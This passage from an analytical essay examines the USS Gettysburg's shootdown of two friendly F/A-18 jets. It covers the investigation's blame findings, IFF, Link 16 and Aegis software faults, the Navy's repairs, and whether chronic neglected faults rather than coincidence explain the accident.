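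The investigation placed most of the blame on the captain. It judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he had little awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some responsibility when he signed the report, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

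The captain left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him of his post. The Washington Times instead describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, and notes that the redacted report does not say whether he was dismissed for cause. The Navy says it held people accountable but has not published names or penalties.

### Software repairs

The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which seems to conflict with its own list of malfunctions in the IFF and the E-2D's radar. In judging the captain, the investigators also included deficiencies in his IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that these deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

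Navy officials told reporters in December 2025 that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown. One official said the problem of getting IFF to work with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting, which exposed a number of faults in Aegis software. The official said the Navy had worked to fix the IFF software and was "on a path to burn down that technical debt", so some repairs were apparently still to come.

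He used the same metaphor as Sculley and colleagues, and it fits fairly well because the trouble lay largely in how IFF, Link 16 and CEC worked together. Officials have not said publicly which faults the money was used to fix, so outsiders can't tell whether the repairs would have given the two jets a friendly label. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, which suggests it did not think better software was enough.

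### Coincidence or neglected faults

The shootdown can look like an unlucky coincidence. A helicopter landed, the watch changed, the E-2D's radar had trouble and the IFF malfunctioned, all while jets were returning from a battle that had started earlier than expected. Eyer compares these events to holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese and writes that they made the engagement inevitable.

But chronic faults make such coincidences much more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ship's radar has reduced coverage 5 per cent of the time, the E-2D's radar is impaired 10 per cent of the time, and IFF and Link 16 each fail 1 per cent of the time. If these faults are independent, all four systems will be impaired together for less than half a second in ten days. If IFF instead fails half the time and Link 16 a third of the time, the overlap grows to 12 minutes. A shared software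 fault would lengthen it further.

The investigators found that both systems had been in poor condition for weeks. Link 16 was "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the shootdown, and several watchstanders described frequent IFF trouble. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of eleven times a day, but does not name its source. Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the Gettysburg's core interoperability system, according to a Business Insider report that Ubirata Online reposted. The problems affected identification, track reporting and weapons coordination, among other functions.

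People knew about many of the faults, but those who needed the information often didn't get it. The ship's crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group left the IFF problems largely unaddressed. The operators on watch that night did not know the state of their equipment. Eyer writes that the Navy's engineers also delivered the Command and Decision software with faults they did not disclose to the ship, and that they had known since 2021 about the one that trapped electronic-warfare reports.

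Neglected faults explain the shootdown better than coincidence does. They account for the long stretches in which friendly aircraft could not reliably identify themselves, while the coincidences mainly explain why the ship fired on that night rather than another. Two of the coincidences were under the crew's control, or at least predictable. Crews schedule their watch changes, and a cruiser's crew knows that landing a helicopter will blind part of the radar. In a careful handover, the outgoing watch could have told the new one which systems were failing and which jets were still in the air.

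The reply to Ding about the Patriot was that known faults can still combine in unforeseen ways. That point partly holds for the details here, since probably nobody predicted that an operator's correct report would get stuck just after another operator's IFF reply had disappeared from view. It holds less well for the outcome, because a ship carries several means of identification in case any one fails, and a crew that knows two of them are failing has good reason to expect a mistaken identity.

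The United States also lost three F-15E fighters to shootdowns over Kuwait in March 2026. Explaining those losses in the same way would require official findings on which identity signals the jets were sending, which systems received them and what the people who fired could see. Without such findings, the losses are not evidence for either explanation.

### The three questions applied to the Gettysburg

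Several components fell short of what their users could reasonably expect. The IFF failed intermittently, Link 16 dropped out and the Aegis software had faults. The public record doesn't include the written requirements for any of them. The crew and the strike group's staff also failed to follow procedures, but the reduced radar coverage was a normal precaution. The case has the several interacting failures that Perrow's definition requires, so it is not a component-interaction accident in Leveson's sense.

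The warnings were specific enough to weaken any claim that nobody could have anticipated the shootdown, though the exact sequence of events was hard to foresee. They concerned this ship and the systems that identify friendly aircraft, and some dated from early in the deployment. Investigators also had evidence that the strike group had trained too little together.

The cross-checks did produce a disagreement, because the lawyer's display showed a friendly aircraft where the cruiser's crew saw a missile. An automatic comparison of the ships' displays could have raised an alarm before the launch if it did not run through the same faulty software. It would have been simpler to show beside every track whether each identity source was working reliably, since a captain has less reason to fire on a track marked "no reply, IFF unreliable" than on one marked "unknown".
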